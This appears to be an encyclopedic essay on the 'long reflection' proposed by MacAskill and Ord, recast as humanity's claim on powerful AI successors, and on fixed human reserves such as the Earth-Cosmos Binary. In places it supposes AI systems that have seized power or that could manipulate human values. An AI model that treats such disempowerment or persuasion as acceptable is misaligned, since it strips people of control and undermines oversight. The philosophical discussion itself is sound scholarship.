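# Humanity's long reflection as a claim against its successors

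## What the claim says and what it is a claim to

The long reflection is a proposed period of safety in which humanity works out what is valuable before taking any radical and irreversible step with its future. Its best-known advocates are the philosophers William MacAskill, in interviews from 2018 onwards, and Toby Ord, who made it the second of three phases in a strategy for humanity in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* collects suggestions for its length that range from centuries to millions of years. In an interview that MichaelA (2020) excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill pictures ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. He compares this, in a future of billions of years, to thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career.

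In MacAskill's picture humans stay in charge throughout, because they have already solved the problem of controlling their AI systems. The proposal changes character if they have not, or if they have handed control over. *Successors* here are artificial minds, or beings descended from them, that surpass humans in ability and come to hold most power or resources. (A human who slowly grew into an equally powerful mind would not be a successor. Whether humans may still do that is part of the dispute.) Once successors exist, "humanity should take its time" becomes a claim on their patience and resources, rather than advice humanity can follow on its own.

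### The offer

Suppose that successors already run nearly everything and bear humans no ill will. They offer to let humanity keep the solar system, with the Earth left as it is, and to let everyone now alive live in comfort, free of disease and poverty, for as long as they like. In exchange, humans give up any say over what happens elsewhere. The settlement is final, so humans cannot ask for more later, even in a thousand years.

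Vladimir Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that if AI development stays on its present course, humans will probably survive and live well on a tiny fraction of the available matter while AIs keep the rest. He estimates that the reachable universe contains about 4 billion galaxies. If each has as many stars as the Milky Way, around a hundred billion, the solar system has one of about 400 billion billion reachable stars.

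The offer would therefore take few resources to make. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that AIs that had seized power could preserve the Earth with less than a billionth of the resources they would eventually reach. A commenter replied that a billionth of the universe may still be a galaxy, and that minds with a better use for a galaxy might not give it up. So we can't safely predict such an offer, but it is still a useful case because it is generous by present standards and many people would accept it.

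The usual way of judging such offers favours accepting them. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, 2021) compares giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds that get far more welfare from each unit of resources, and giving humans 0.01% and digital minds the rest. On a total utilitarian view, the split is almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that it may also be at least 90% as desirable from "an ordinary human perspective" as humans having everything, since even the small share would be astronomically rich. That share is 400,000 galaxies on Nesov's count, far more than an offer of the solar system, but both offers are judged by what humans ordinarily want.

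A *static reserve* is a territory or share of resources, large or small, that someone permanently sets aside for humans, sized to their present wants. Nobody may resize it when those wants change. Shulman and Bostrom present their split as a compromise between moral views and do not insist that its size be final, but if successors made it final, it would be a static reserve of 400,000 galaxies.

### The argument against accepting

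The case for turning the offer down runs as follows.

1. Human values and ambitions have changed, and they may change again.
2. Such change is legitimate only if it comes from deliberation that is unhurried and free of manipulation.
3. Humans have not yet deliberated in this way about the long-term future.
4. A final settlement fixed to present wants removes futures that such deliberation might choose.
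5. It is wrong to remove a future from people who might choose it before they have had the chance to consider it.
6. Therefore successors should not impose such a settlement, and humans should not accept one, yet.

MacAskill's evidence for past change is moral error. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he thought slavery was justified because some people's good lives depended on it. MacAskill infers that people today probably hold views that their descendants will find just as appalling. Ambitions can change too. Nesov holds in *Levels of Doom* that a good future for humanity must leave biological humans the resources and freedom to become far greater minds if they choose, with "no hard ceiling on relevance". Few people now want to think a thousand times faster or live as several copies at once, but that is weak evidence about what people will want after such things have been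 possible for centuries.

The condition on legitimacy is needed because not every change of mind deserves deference. Suppose the successors accept a delay and spend it making excellent films that praise life in a small, quiet solar system. After two generations, humans no longer want anything else. Their values have changed, but it would be odd to say that they had worked anything out. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that powerful AIs might persuade humans easily, and that new neurological techniques might let someone adjust human motives directly. Haste can do similar damage without a manipulator. A person who edits her own motives after poorly predicting the result may not want to undo the edit, because she will judge it by her new motives.

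The condition is less clear on how much help from AI it permits. MacAskill would let AI systems do moral philosophy and present arguments to people, but people would still judge what is right and wrong, or hand that judgement over only gradually. He thinks it reckless to tell a clever machine to find out what is right and then do it.

*Foreclosure* is the removal of a possible future before those concerned have had the chance to consider it. According to the fourth premise, the offer does this. Nesov argues that because a given quantity of matter supports only so much computation, humans confined to a small share cannot grow to the level of the strongest minds in charge, however well those minds look after them. If half of humanity concludes in 800 years, after careful thought, that it wants to grow to that level, its ancestors will already have given up that future without ever having wanted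 it, and probably without noticing.

The argument's moral force comes from the fifth premise, which implies that successors should not impose. It also implies that living humans should not accept the offer, because the people who would sign are not the only ones concerned. Someone who believes that a generation may dispose of its inheritance as it likes can agree with every other premise and still accept.

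The word "yet" limits the conclusion. The argument does not show that a solar system is too little. Humans might reflect for ten thousand years and decide that a solar system was what they wanted all along, and they could then accept it with a clear conscience.

### Reversible and irreversible settlements

The successors can use resources and still keep them available, as long as their settlement can be undone. For example, they could live by a nearby star's light for ten thousand years under an agreement to vacate on request, then hand it over with most of its fuel unspent. But if they dismantled the star for raw material, no later agreement could bring it back.

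*Lock-in* is a state in which values, institutions or allocations can no longer be changed in practice. Dismantling a star locks in an allocation physically. Bostrom and Shulman describe another route, "treaty bots", which are AI systems that enforce an agreement permanently and copy themselves exactly so that they never drift from its original terms. Such a system could hold the boundary of a human reserve for as long as it ran, against both successors who wanted to shrink the reserve and humans who had outgrown it. Lock-in can also be psychological, if people change in a way that removes their will to change back. Bostrom and Shulman warn against this in particular when they advise against making too many specific permanent choices early. They suggest instead securing enough opportunity for careful reflection and letting the long-term future depend on the outcome of that reflection.

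*Option value* is the worth of keeping a choice open because one may later learn something that changes it. A couple who rent for a year in an unfamiliar town before buying a house there pay for the chance to find out that they dislike it. If they were certain to stay, or certain to learn nothing during the year, the extra rent would gain them nothing. If successors leave a thousand stars intact on humanity's behalf, the option value of those stars likewise depends on how likely humans are to learn something that bears on the choice, and on how much difference it would make.

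The option's value also depends on who holds it when the time comes. Lukas Gloor, in an essay that MichaelA also excerpts, argues this against people who want to prevent extinction mainly so that wiser descendants can decide what to do. He argues that if careful and compassionate people end up in control, they will already have averted most bad futures. The bad futures to fear are those in which events pass a point of no return and such people never get control. He grants that option value counts for something, but much less than its proponents suppose. Applied to successors, his point is that an open choice is worth little to humans who have meanwhile lost the ability to make it well.

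### Time, protection and resources

"Give us a long reflection" runs together requests for three different things, and successors could grant any one of them while refusing the others.

*Time* to deliberate means that no deadline forces an answer. Successors could grant it by waiting ten thousand years before signing any agreement. But if they keep filling the universe and lobbying humans during that period, it will be doubtful by the end whether humans' opinions are their own, and there will be nothing left to apply them to.

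*Protection* here means safety from both catastrophe and manipulation. Ord calls safety from catastrophe *existential security*, a condition in which the risk of permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. To prevent manipulation, Bostrom and Shulman suggest guardian AIs that stand between humans and very persuasive systems, along with early limits on deploying such systems. Successors could provide all these safeguards and still give humanity too little time to reflect. Protection may also cause some lock-in. Critics summarised in the *Long reflection* entry object that virtually eliminating existential risk would require large, irreversible decisions about global governance and space, which the reflection was supposed to consider first.

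*Resources* must be kept available for the result if a conclusion is to make a difference. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively list some minimum shares, each with a weaker case than the one before: a fantastically good life for everybody, including the option of "posthuman" development; a quadrillionth of the accessible universe for each person, or about 400,000 stars on the figures above; and control of perhaps a tenth of all resources for humanity as it now exists. Successors could hand over the full tenth immediately but require humans to commit it within a year. MacAskill once considered dividing the universe equally among everyone alive and letting them trade. He thought the outcome might be pretty good, but he worried that if moral questions have a correct answer, many owners would miss it.

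The opening offer gives humans unlimited time and could give them excellent protection. Ten billion people could debate the meaning of life in their solar system until the sun dies, but they could not act on any conclusion that required more than one star. The dispute over a static reserve is therefore mostly about resources, which are also the part of the claim that would require the greatest sacrifice from successors.

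### The objection

Humans ask their successors to hold resources in reserve until the reflection is over, but the reflection has no natural end, and no test distinguishes a finished moral inquiry from a stalled one. The argument's opening premise, that values may change again, adds to the problem. It will be as true in ten thousand years as it is today, so anyone who finds it a good reason to wait now will still find it one then. MacAskill allows that some fundamental questions may never be resolved, and that people might then compromise by giving different values different parts of the universe. But somebody would still have to show that a question could not be resolved, and a very long disagreement is not enough to show that.

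Humanity's successors bear the *cost of delay*, which is the value lost because resources stay unused, or drift out of reach, while a decision waits. Ordinarily, the person who wants to keep an option open bears that cost, as the couple do when they pay their rent. Here humans hold the option and decide when to stop deliberating, and they live comfortably while others bear the cost. Those others need not be like rich landlords who would hardly notice the loss. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that digital minds could turn the same resources into vastly more welfare than humans can, so the stars held back for a human decision that may never come could have supported enormous numbers of good lives. An objector can accept that foreclosure wrongs humans and still ask why a possible human wish, which nobody yet has, should outweigh the interests of minds that exist and could use the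 resources now.

Two further ideas would change what humans are asking for. *Deep reflection* is a thorough examination of what to do with the future, done quickly with the help of advanced AI. If it is possible, the wait could be short, but humans would rely heavily on machines for deliberation that was meant to be free of manipulation. *Viatopia* is MacAskill's word for an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future is. A society might be on track long before its members agree about where it is heading. Humans who aimed for viatopia would be asking successors for a share in a well-run common society, and that share need not include an empty stretch of the universe reserved for them.

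## Toby Ord's proposal for a long reflection

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord proposes the long reflection as the second of three phases in a strategy for humanity as a whole. Humanity first makes itself safe, which Ord calls reaching existential security. It then works out which future would be best, in the long reflection, and only then begins to bring that future about, which he calls achieving our potential. Ord did not conceive the long reflection as a demand on anyone else. Anyone who makes it a claim against humanity's successors will want to reuse his reasons, but some of them hold only if the phases come in his order.

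### The three phases

Ord defines an *existential risk* as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would destroy it, as would an unrecoverable collapse or an inescapable dystopia. Humans are now the main source of such risks, and Ord does not expect humanity to survive many centuries at the present level of danger.

Ord therefore puts existential security first, which requires humanity to get through the dangers of the next few decades and build lasting safeguards against later ones. The risk does not have to reach zero, but even a low risk adds up. At a steady 1% per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, about a twentieth of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead fell by a tenth every century, from 1% to 0.9%, then 0.81%, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

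Even a small risk of existential catastrophe adds up over a very long reflection. At a risk of 1% per century, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years of deliberation and practically no chance of surviving a million. To hold the total risk of a 10,000-year reflection to 1%, humanity would have to bring the average risk down to about one in a million per year.

The aim of the long reflection is to reach a final answer about which kind of future is best. This may be the true answer, if moral questions have true answers, or otherwise the one people would converge on by reflecting well. Either way, people need conditions in which good arguments tend to win. Ord warns in *The Precipice* that truth is only one of the things that help an idea spread and last, though it matters more where people encourage rigorous debate.

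Achieving humanity's potential might mean settling the galaxy or staying at home, depending on what humanity concludes from the long reflection. For the plan to work, humanity must still have the means and the freedom to do either.

Ord puts safety before reflection because humanity might otherwise die before it finishes reflecting. Reflection comes before action because humanity might otherwise carry out the wrong project successfully, and once people who share a mistake have settled a million worlds, there may be nobody left in a position to correct it.

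Felix Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, discusses the objection that achieving safety may itself require irreversible decisions. Humanity might have to alter its own nature to become safe, even though whether to do so would be one of the main questions for the reflection. Stocker also doubts that anyone could eliminate every existential risk without increasing the risk of suffering on a vast scale, or at least changing it unpredictably. People in the reflection might view what their ancestors did for safety as people now view the environmental damage of the Industrial Revolution. The objection is a reason to prefer safeguards that humanity can undo, such as an inspection agency, over ones it may be unable to undo, such as a world government with total surveillance. It does not justify starting the reflection while humanity is still in danger.

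### The case for reflecting first

Ord's historical argument adds to MacAskill's point about Aristotle. In *The Long Reflection*, an extract from the book, Ord (2020) observes that it can be hard to tell from one year to the next whether things are getting better or worse. Over centuries, though, he sees a clear decline in persecution and intolerance, and a marked rise in personal freedom and political equality. He adds that even the most progressive countries have a long way to go, citing the injustice done to billions of animals in the modern meat industry. This record gives him reason to wait, because people today are probably making serious mistakes and people who have had more time tend to make fewer of them.

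The evidence that time improves moral views is weaker than the evidence of moral error. Every society judges the past by its own standards, so even one whose values had drifted at random would see its history as progress. A commenter on Wei Dai's post *The Long (Self-)Correction* raises a different doubt, arguing that decency has simply become easier and better rewarded. A rich person in 2026 can pay servants and does not need slaves, and public figures who misbehave are caught on camera and punished. People condemn cruelty to animals but go on paying for it. If the commenter is right, another thousand years of debate might achieve little unless circumstances also changed. But this can't fully explain moral progress, since campaigners against slavery were arguing with people who still profited from it. The historical record seems to show that moral views can improve over centuries, but not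 that they will keep improving if left alone.

Ord's case also rests on the size of the decision. Later generations can usually repair the mistakes one generation makes on one planet, but a decision about how to settle the galaxy might be irreversible and last for a very long time. In the interviews that MichaelA collected, MacAskill estimates that the Earth has between half a billion and a billion habitable years left and that the stars will burn for another hundred trillion years. With so much at stake, the option value of waiting can be high even if the chance of learning something important is modest.

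Finally, people know more about what to avoid than about what to aim for. Dai quotes a sentence from Ord's book: "The study of the positive is at a much earlier stage of development." Nearly everyone agrees that famine and torture are bad, which is enough to run a famine relief programme but not to choose between a galaxy of a few very long-lived people who make great art and a galaxy of a vast number of people who are simply happy. This difference also supports Ord's order, in which humanity pursues existential security first and chooses what to do with the galaxy later. Humanity already has the moral knowledge it needs for the first step, because almost every view condemns extinction and inescapable dystopia.

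### What Ord added in 2026

*The Precipice* was not fully explicit about whether the reflection would come before or after *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far surpasses humans in nearly every ability. The question came up again when Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, argued that humans are too flawed to build such AI safely and need a long process of repair, not just time to think. Dai asked Ord which he had meant, and the answer is in the comments under that post on the forum LessWrong. The commenter appears to be Ord, since he describes the long reflection as his own and MacAskill's proposal, and Dai addresses him as "Toby" and calls *The Precipice* "your book".

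Ord replied that he had pictured the reflection as coming before superintelligence, partly because humanity does not have to take the risk of building superintelligence. In an ideally managed world, people would instead develop many narrower and safer tools to help them think, such as Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematics program Mathematica. They would hold back a dangerous technology until they were sure the risk was low, found a low-risk version, or learned that the risk was unavoidable. They could then adopt it if they judged it worth having. Ord says he never proposed banning all new technology until the reflection ends, the plan he thinks Robin Hanson attacks. He wants to delay only radical steps, such as superintelligence or the spread of humanity through the galaxy.

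Ord also wants the reflection to have no formal structure. He thinks philosophy, politics, civil society and religion have together produced dramatic moral improvement over thousands of years, very messily and with nobody in charge. The reflection would continue that process and add scientific work on what humanity can achieve and the drawbacks of each path. Ord thinks there are ways to do better than leaving everything to chance, but he fears that trying to formalise the process might increase the danger of getting stuck. He concedes that "first eliminate all traps, then reflect" is a simplification. Some traps would remain, but he expects them to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. Dai is less confident. He thinks humanity will not be secure until it has largely corrected itself, because it might end the process early out of overconfidence.

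Ord believes that MacAskill also pictured the reflection as coming before superintelligence, but MacAskill's 2018 interviews don't fit that account well. In one, the interviewer summarizes the sequence as first controlling AI, on the way to what might be superintelligence, and then reflecting. MacAskill agrees, saying "then comes the million years of philosophy". His more recent idea of viatopia is explicitly about the world after superintelligence. So "long reflection" can mean a period without superintelligence or a period in which humans have it under control. Neither version includes successors who hold their own power and have plans for the same stars.

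### How long it would last

The durations in the *Long reflection* entry differ by a factor of several thousand, partly because they rest on different assumptions. One of the figures comes from the Global Priorities Institute, a former research centre at the University of Oxford.

| Proposal | Length | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | "centuries (or more)" | Humanity has already reached existential security |
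| Global Priorities Institute, 2019 | Perhaps tens of thousands of years | Civilisation dedicates itself to the question, perhaps with improved cognitive ability |
| MacAskill, January 2018 | 10,000 years, or tens of thousands | Extinction risk is close to zero, intelligence and technology far exceed today's, and nobody moves to the stars |
| MacAskill, September 2018 | Perhaps a million years | Humans control the AI systems that run the economy, and the future is astronomically long |
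| Ord, 2026 | Ideally thousands of years, with millions as an upper bound | Superintelligence does not yet exist, and humanity has removed the worst traps |

The institute and MacAskill give longer periods than Ord did in 2020, even though they allow for improved minds, which might be expected to finish sooner. This is because the figures measure different things. MacAskill is mostly concerned with how much time humanity can spare for thinking. A million years is a fifth of one per cent of the shorter estimate of the Earth's remaining time, and a far smaller share of the lifetime of the stars. Ord's "thousands of years" is closer to an estimate of how long the thinking would take. He infers from the progress of the last three thousand years, often made in very difficult conditions by a few scattered people with the freedom to think about such things, that humanity should succeed with enough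 time and no traps.

That inference is consistent with very different lengths for the reflection. Ten billion educated people might need only a few centuries if progress was slow because so few people could work on the questions. But extra thinkers will not speed it up much if it was slow because each generation has to live with a new idea before the next can see what is wrong with it. Nobody knows which explanation is closer to the truth, and none of the proposals includes a model of how moral inquiry advances.

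Ord's upper bound, like MacAskill's million years, is an estimate of how long humanity could wait without losing much of its future. He has calculated that it would take millions of years for the losses to become an appreciable fraction of that future. *The Precipice* makes the same argument against haste. Whole galaxies recede out of reach every year, but the loss is slow as a share of the total. The institute is more cautious than either philosopher. Its agenda treats the reflection as a research question, including whether humanity's situation calls for one at all.

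Under Ord's plan, this vagueness about length does little harm, because humanity can decide as it goes along. Successors in control of the galaxy would have more reason to object to it, since "a long reflection" could mean leaving some stars alone for three centuries or for a million years.

### When successors arrive first

In Ord's order, no successor has to wait. If humanity puts off building superintelligence for five thousand years, the minds it would have built do not exist during those years, and none of them sits beside an untouched star wishing to use it. The people who pay for the delay are humans, such as those who die of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured. (Someone who counts the welfare of all possible beings will say that the delay loses a great deal even so. But there is no existing successor who could complain of it.)

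Humanity would have a claim against its successors only if they arrived before the reflection was finished. Most obviously, this could happen if a company or government built them without waiting. It could also happen within Ord's plan, because he would let humanity adopt a radical technology once people had judged it safe and worthwhile, even if other questions were still open. People who deliberately built successors partway through the reflection could at least decide beforehand what to ask of them. If a company or government had already built them, humanity would have to ask afterwards, probably from a position of weakness.

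Ord's main reason for delaying superintelligence is to avoid the risk of creating it. In either case, that reason no longer applies, because somebody has already taken the risk. His other reasons still apply to different degrees.

Ord's proposal offers a choice between humans now and humans later, so evidence that humans now are mistaken is evidence for waiting. If successors could also do the thinking, humanity's record of moral error is still a reason to avoid haste, but it no longer settles who should do that thinking. If successors reason about ethics better than humans do, the record looks like a reason to leave the question to them. But if they learned their ethics from human writing, they may have inherited the same blind spots, and the record is then a reason for them not to act quickly either.

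Much the same holds for the immature study of what is good, except that here it matters what kind of answer humanity is looking for. Two commenters under Dai's post disagree about this. One compares a person's true values to the prime factors of an enormous number, which are fixed but which even the best search method may miss. The other replies that values may have no such independent target, because what people arrive at by reflecting may simply be the goal. If the first commenter is right, successors might find the answer quickly and explain it, and humans would need time only to check the explanation. If the second is right, humans cannot get the answer without doing the reflecting, unless successors can predict exactly where it would lead. The claim against successors is therefore much stronger on the second view. Ord's description of a final answer allows for both.

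The size of the decision still matters just as much, but it now counts both for and against waiting. The larger the future, the worse a mistake would be, and the more successors give up while they wait.

Humans come to depend on others for existential security. Benevolent successors might well provide it better than humans could, since they could prevent wars and pandemics that human institutions would miss. But humans would then be safe only as long as the successors still wanted them to be. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe also has an awkward consequence if successors hold humanity to the solar-system settlement against its later wishes. If humanity's potential means what humans and their descendants could have become, this is an existential catastrophe even though nobody gets hurt. If successors count as part of humanity, they may preserve its potential, and the people in the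 solar system have a more ordinary complaint.

Informality is the part of the proposal that depends most on the original order. Ord can do without a formal structure because the participants are all human and none of them is strong enough to take the galaxy while the others are still talking. His trust that traps will develop slowly also comes from a history in which human ideas competed with other human ideas at human speed. Successors could change what people believe within a few years, and might do so without any wish to manipulate, by taking over most of the thinking. Another commenter under Dai's post suggests that moral progress came from a large network of people with different blind spots who corrected one another, and that a few very prolific AI systems that tend to give similar answers could come to dominate it.

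Humans who wanted successors to wait would therefore need terms that specify which resources successors must leave alone and for how long, who may speak for humanity, and who decides that the reflection is over. Ord avoided such rules because the wrong ones might trap humanity, and that danger remains when rules become necessary. It may even grow, because the terms that are easiest to write down and check are also the hardest to adjust. The simplest is a boundary in space between humans and successors.

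## The Earth-Cosmos Binary, a reserve with a fixed boundary

Seth Baum and Andrea Owe (2022) propose such a boundary in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*. They would preserve the Earth and some of the space around it for humans and other Earth life, and remake the rest of the reachable universe into whatever has the most moral value. They wrote the paper at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, and the journal *Futures* published a version in April 2026. Baum (2026) summarizes the proposal on his website as conserving the Earth and its vicinity "in roughly its current condition".

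The paper opens with a thought experiment in which humans find a genie that will grant one wish. The genie can do anything the laws of physics allow, but it can't reason about ethics, so humans can't tell it to do whatever is right. Baum and Owe think advanced AI might give humans something close to this power. They use the term *radical optimisation* for rearranging matter so that it scores as high as possible by some standard, such as happiness or a mixture of happiness and biodiversity.

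Humans are probably not the best arrangement of matter by any such standard, because evolution shaped them to reproduce. A genie told to maximise welfare might therefore replace everybody with something capable of more welfare. Many people feel both that improving things is good and that the death of everyone would be a terrible loss, even if something superior replaced them. The Earth-Cosmos Binary applies each of these intuitions in a separate region.

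Baum and Owe leave open where the boundary runs, what standard governs the optimisation outside it, and what happens inside it. They defend only the general structure, and call the case for it strong but not definitive. They imagine humans choosing the arrangement for themselves. Successors who already held power could offer humans the same terms, and with a tight boundary this would be much the same as the offer of the solar system.

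### What each side gives up

Baum and Owe mainly argue that the binary is a good moral compromise because neither side sacrifices much. The Milky Way has an estimated 100 billion to a trillion stars, and the universe has a similar number of galaxies. Most of those galaxies may be out of reach, but even a small part of the universe is vastly larger than the Earth. People who want optimisation could give up the solar system, or even the Milky Way, and still get nearly everything. By Nesov's count, the Milky Way is one of four billion reachable galaxies.

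People who want preservation would also seem to lose little. Apart from the five interstellar probes that Baum and Owe count, Earth life has only received the stars' light. The binary might restrict future space missions and astronomy, but life could otherwise go on much as it does now. Here Baum and Owe measure the sacrifice by what Earth life does today, which is the weakness of any static reserve.

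Nick Bostrom considered a similar compromise in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose that the true morality requires an AI to produce as much pleasure as possible. The AI might convert the universe into *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce the most pleasure, and kill everyone by doing so. Bostrom would rather set the Milky Way aside for humans and animals and let the AI convert the other hundred billion galaxies. He argues that this would achieve almost as much good with far less harm to humanity.

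Olle Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objects to the words "as a fraction". The choice between converting everything and sparing the Milky Way affects only the Milky Way, so what happens in other galaxies should be irrelevant, just as a murderer can't defend himself by pointing out that seven billion other people are still alive. He imagines that the reserve supports 10<sup>24</sup> beings, where hedonium could have supported 10<sup>45</sup> even happier ones. Anyone who thinks morality demands the larger total would then have to call the reserve a worse act than every crime in history. Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for the reserve but doubts that it is consistent with giving great weight to morality.

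The absolute loss is larger because digital minds are more efficient. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* gives the example of an energy budget that could support one human for a month or ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Some of those minds might otherwise be deleted after a short existence, as newer versions replaced them, and so could have an especially strong claim to the energy.

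How large a sacrifice a reserve is therefore depends on how one measures it. Nearly any reserve is a small fraction of the total, so the compromise argument gives no reason to draw the boundary tightly. On Nesov's count, even a thousand galaxies would be only one part in four million. In absolute terms, though, a single solar system is already a lot to give up.

Baum and Owe have another argument that works even if amounts matter. Preservation may have value of its own, which could outweigh the value of optimisation on Earth but not elsewhere, because the Earth is the only known planet with a rich biosphere. If so, the binary would be the best arrangement and not merely a compromise. But this gives humans no reason to keep lifeless star systems, since nothing comparable to the Earth's existing biosphere would be lost if successors used them. Humans who want to reserve such systems need a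 different reason, such as the chance that they will later find a good use for them.

The case for the binary is also political. People might go to war over whether to build a technology that could replace humanity, or over whose values it should serve. When Baum and Owe wrote, the world had about 13,400 nuclear weapons. A plan that spares humans and still permits optimisation might satisfy enough people to avoid such a war, without requiring any participant to accept something they objected to. Baum and Owe concede that a fair process should also consider everyone the decision affects, most of whom can't take part and could at best be represented by proxy.

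This concession matters a great deal if the agreement is permanent. The people who compromise are humans alive at the time, some favouring preservation and others optimisation. The minds that would live outside the boundary do not exist yet, and neither do the humans who might one day regret it. The agreement could keep the peace between its signatories and still be unfair to those future minds and humans.

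### Room to grow and freedom to change

Baum and Owe write that preservation allows some change, but "there cannot be too much change". Humanity may develop inside the reserve as long as it continues to exist. They do not say how much change is too much. They mention people who merge with machines or upload their minds, but set these cases aside to focus on clear cases of replacement. They also grant that Earth life would have no opportunity to expand beyond Earth's vicinity, assuming it plays no part in the optimisation outside.

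The boundary limits how much matter and energy humans can use, and the rule against great change limits what they may become. A settlement could include either restriction without the other. Bostrom's Milky Way reserve has a boundary but would give its inhabitants "the opportunity to develop into beatific posthuman spirits". *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* likewise considers optimising everything outside a "realm of posthuman civilisation". Conversely, humans much like those alive today could spread through every reachable galaxy under a rule that nobody may alter human nature.

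Suppose a woman in the year 2800 wants to become a digital mind and think a thousand times faster than she does now. If the reserve's boundary were the only restriction, she could do it as long as the reserve had enough energy to spare. A rule against great change would forbid it however much energy was available. If both restrictions applied, persuading successors to lift one of them might not help her.

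The rule is harder to justify as a sacrifice for the successors' benefit, since humans who transform themselves inside their own territory use none of the matter outside it. Successors might still want the rule for safety, because a civilisation of powerful minds inside the reserve could threaten them in ways ordinary humans could not. Other inhabitants might want it too, because a few enormous minds could easily crowd out people and animals who wished to stay as they were. These are reasons to regulate what people do to one another and to their neighbours, but they don't obviously justify a permanent limit on what anyone may become.

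Humans might also be free to leave. If the woman could join the minds outside, the binary would close off much less for her than for humanity as a whole. But the matter outside is arranged to meet one standard as well as possible, and a former human is unlikely to be the best arrangement by that standard. The freedom to leave would be worth more in a version Baum and Owe call a *pienary*, which divides the outside into slices, like a pie, and optimises each for a different set of moral values. A newcomer might find a slice whose inhabitants valued people like her.

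### How long a generous reserve lasts

Suppose that humans receive a reserve with a thousand times the resources they need when the boundary takes effect, and that their demand then grows by 2 per cent a year. After *t* years, demand is 1.02<sup>*t*</sup> times its original level. It reaches the limit of the reserve when

1.02<sup>*t*</sup> = 1,000, so *t* = ln 1,000 / ln 1.02 ≈ 349 years.

Demand doubles every 35 years, so it multiplies by 1,024 in 350 years. A reserve a thousand times larger, holding a million times present needs, would last only another 350 years. How long a reserve lasts depends much more on the growth rate than on its size.

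| Annual growth in demand | Reserve of 1,000 times present needs | Reserve of 1,000,000 times present needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No limit from growth | No limit from growth |
| 0.1% | About 6,900 years | About 13,800 years |
| 0.5% | About 1,400 years | About 2,800 years |
| 1% | About 700 years | About 1,400 years |
| 2% | About 350 years | About 700 years |

This example doesn't imply that such growth is desirable, or even likely. Humans might decide that they have enough and keep their demand constant for a million years. No division of the universe could satisfy 2 per cent growth for long. The Sun gives off roughly twenty trillion times as much energy as humans now use. At 2 per cent a year, demand would exceed the Sun's output in about 1,500 years, and the output of every star in Nesov's four billion galaxies in about 3,900 years, long before anyone could reach most of them. Humans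 can't reasonably demand a reserve that they would never outgrow, because no such reserve exists if growth continues.

The example does show that we can infer little from "a thousand times what they need" about whether humans will have enough in a few centuries. To know that, whoever drew the boundary would have to know what later humans will want, which the long reflection is partly meant to find out. Demand could also jump suddenly. Shulman and Bostrom expect the cost of running a digital mind faster to rise roughly in line with its speed, at least at first. If a population of digital minds chose to live a thousand times faster, it could need close to a thousand times as much hardware without adding any members.

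### Why the boundary would be hard to move

If the reserve proved too small, it could be hard to enlarge. Baum and Owe expect optimisation to start just outside the boundary, the nearest place to begin, and to spread outwards, so successors would first use up the stars that humans could most easily have reached. When humans wanted more room 350 years later, the minds living just outside the boundary might have nowhere else to go.

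Baum and Owe consider what an AI should do if it discovers a better method of optimisation after it has remade the region around the Earth. It could remake that region again, but the minds there would then face replacement by something superior, as humans did at the start. Baum and Owe suggest leaving the region alone and using the new method farther out. This gives three zones instead of two, an *Earth-Cosmos Ternary*, and the process could continue indefinitely. If the minds in the first remade region deserve protection from better minds, they presumably also deserve it from humans who want more space.

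In this version, humans can apply what they learn only to the region they already have, while the successors can apply what they learn to each new region.

Baum and Owe are willing to change the arrangement for aliens. In one variant, which they call *Indigenous Cosmic Cheese*, other inhabited or specially valuable planets get their own reserves, like holes in the Swiss cheese of an optimised universe. They also consider remaking the optimised regions if an alien civilisation turns out to have better values than those from Earth. If that would be acceptable, it is hard to see why a conclusion that humans reached after thousands of years of reflection could never justify remaking them too. The preprint does not discuss this possibility, and Baum and Owe treat the merits of postponing the whole decision, including through Ord's long reflection, as outside its scope.

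A reserve limited to the Earth would also last only as long as the planet stays habitable. The American Geophysical Union's news item *How long life on Earth could last* (2026) mentions a study that may put that limit hundreds of millions of years later than earlier estimates did. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026) examines huge engineering projects that could protect the Earth from dangers such as a brighter Sun and the loss of its water. Even people who wanted only to keep the Earth roughly as it is would eventually have to change a good deal around it, and a tight boundary might leave them without the means to do so.

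### Thinking without a gun to one's head

The strongest reason to offer humans a guaranteed refuge is that it might help them think more fairly about which future is best. The forum post *Sanctuary for Humans* assumes that humans have made AI safe and will probably decide the future of the universe. They might fill it with biological humans, or with something much stranger, such as digital people or hedonium. The stranger future might be better. For example, if digital people need far fewer resources, a universe of them could hold thousands or millions of times as many good lives. But humans who expect to die in that future have a powerful motive to find arguments against it. They may also distrust anyone who argues for it, because some people might be eager to get rid of humanity for no good reason.

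The post compares this to reasoning with a gun pointed at one's head. It proposes promising everyone now alive a permanent sanctuary and reserving the Earth or the solar system "for humans and humans only". People could then consider the rest of the universe without fearing for their lives. At worst, one star system out of perhaps a septillion (10<sup>24</sup>) would be worse than it might have been, and choosing a slightly better future for all the others could easily make up for that. A septillion is the top of the range that Baum and Owe's figures give for the whole universe, reachable or not, but the sanctuary would be a tiny share of the stars even by Nesov's smaller count.

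This is a plausible account of how fear distorts judgement, and it counts against keeping humans insecure to make them take the question seriously. But a refuge could also make people complacent. Someone who knows that her family is safe whatever happens elsewhere may think less carefully about the other stars, or not at all.

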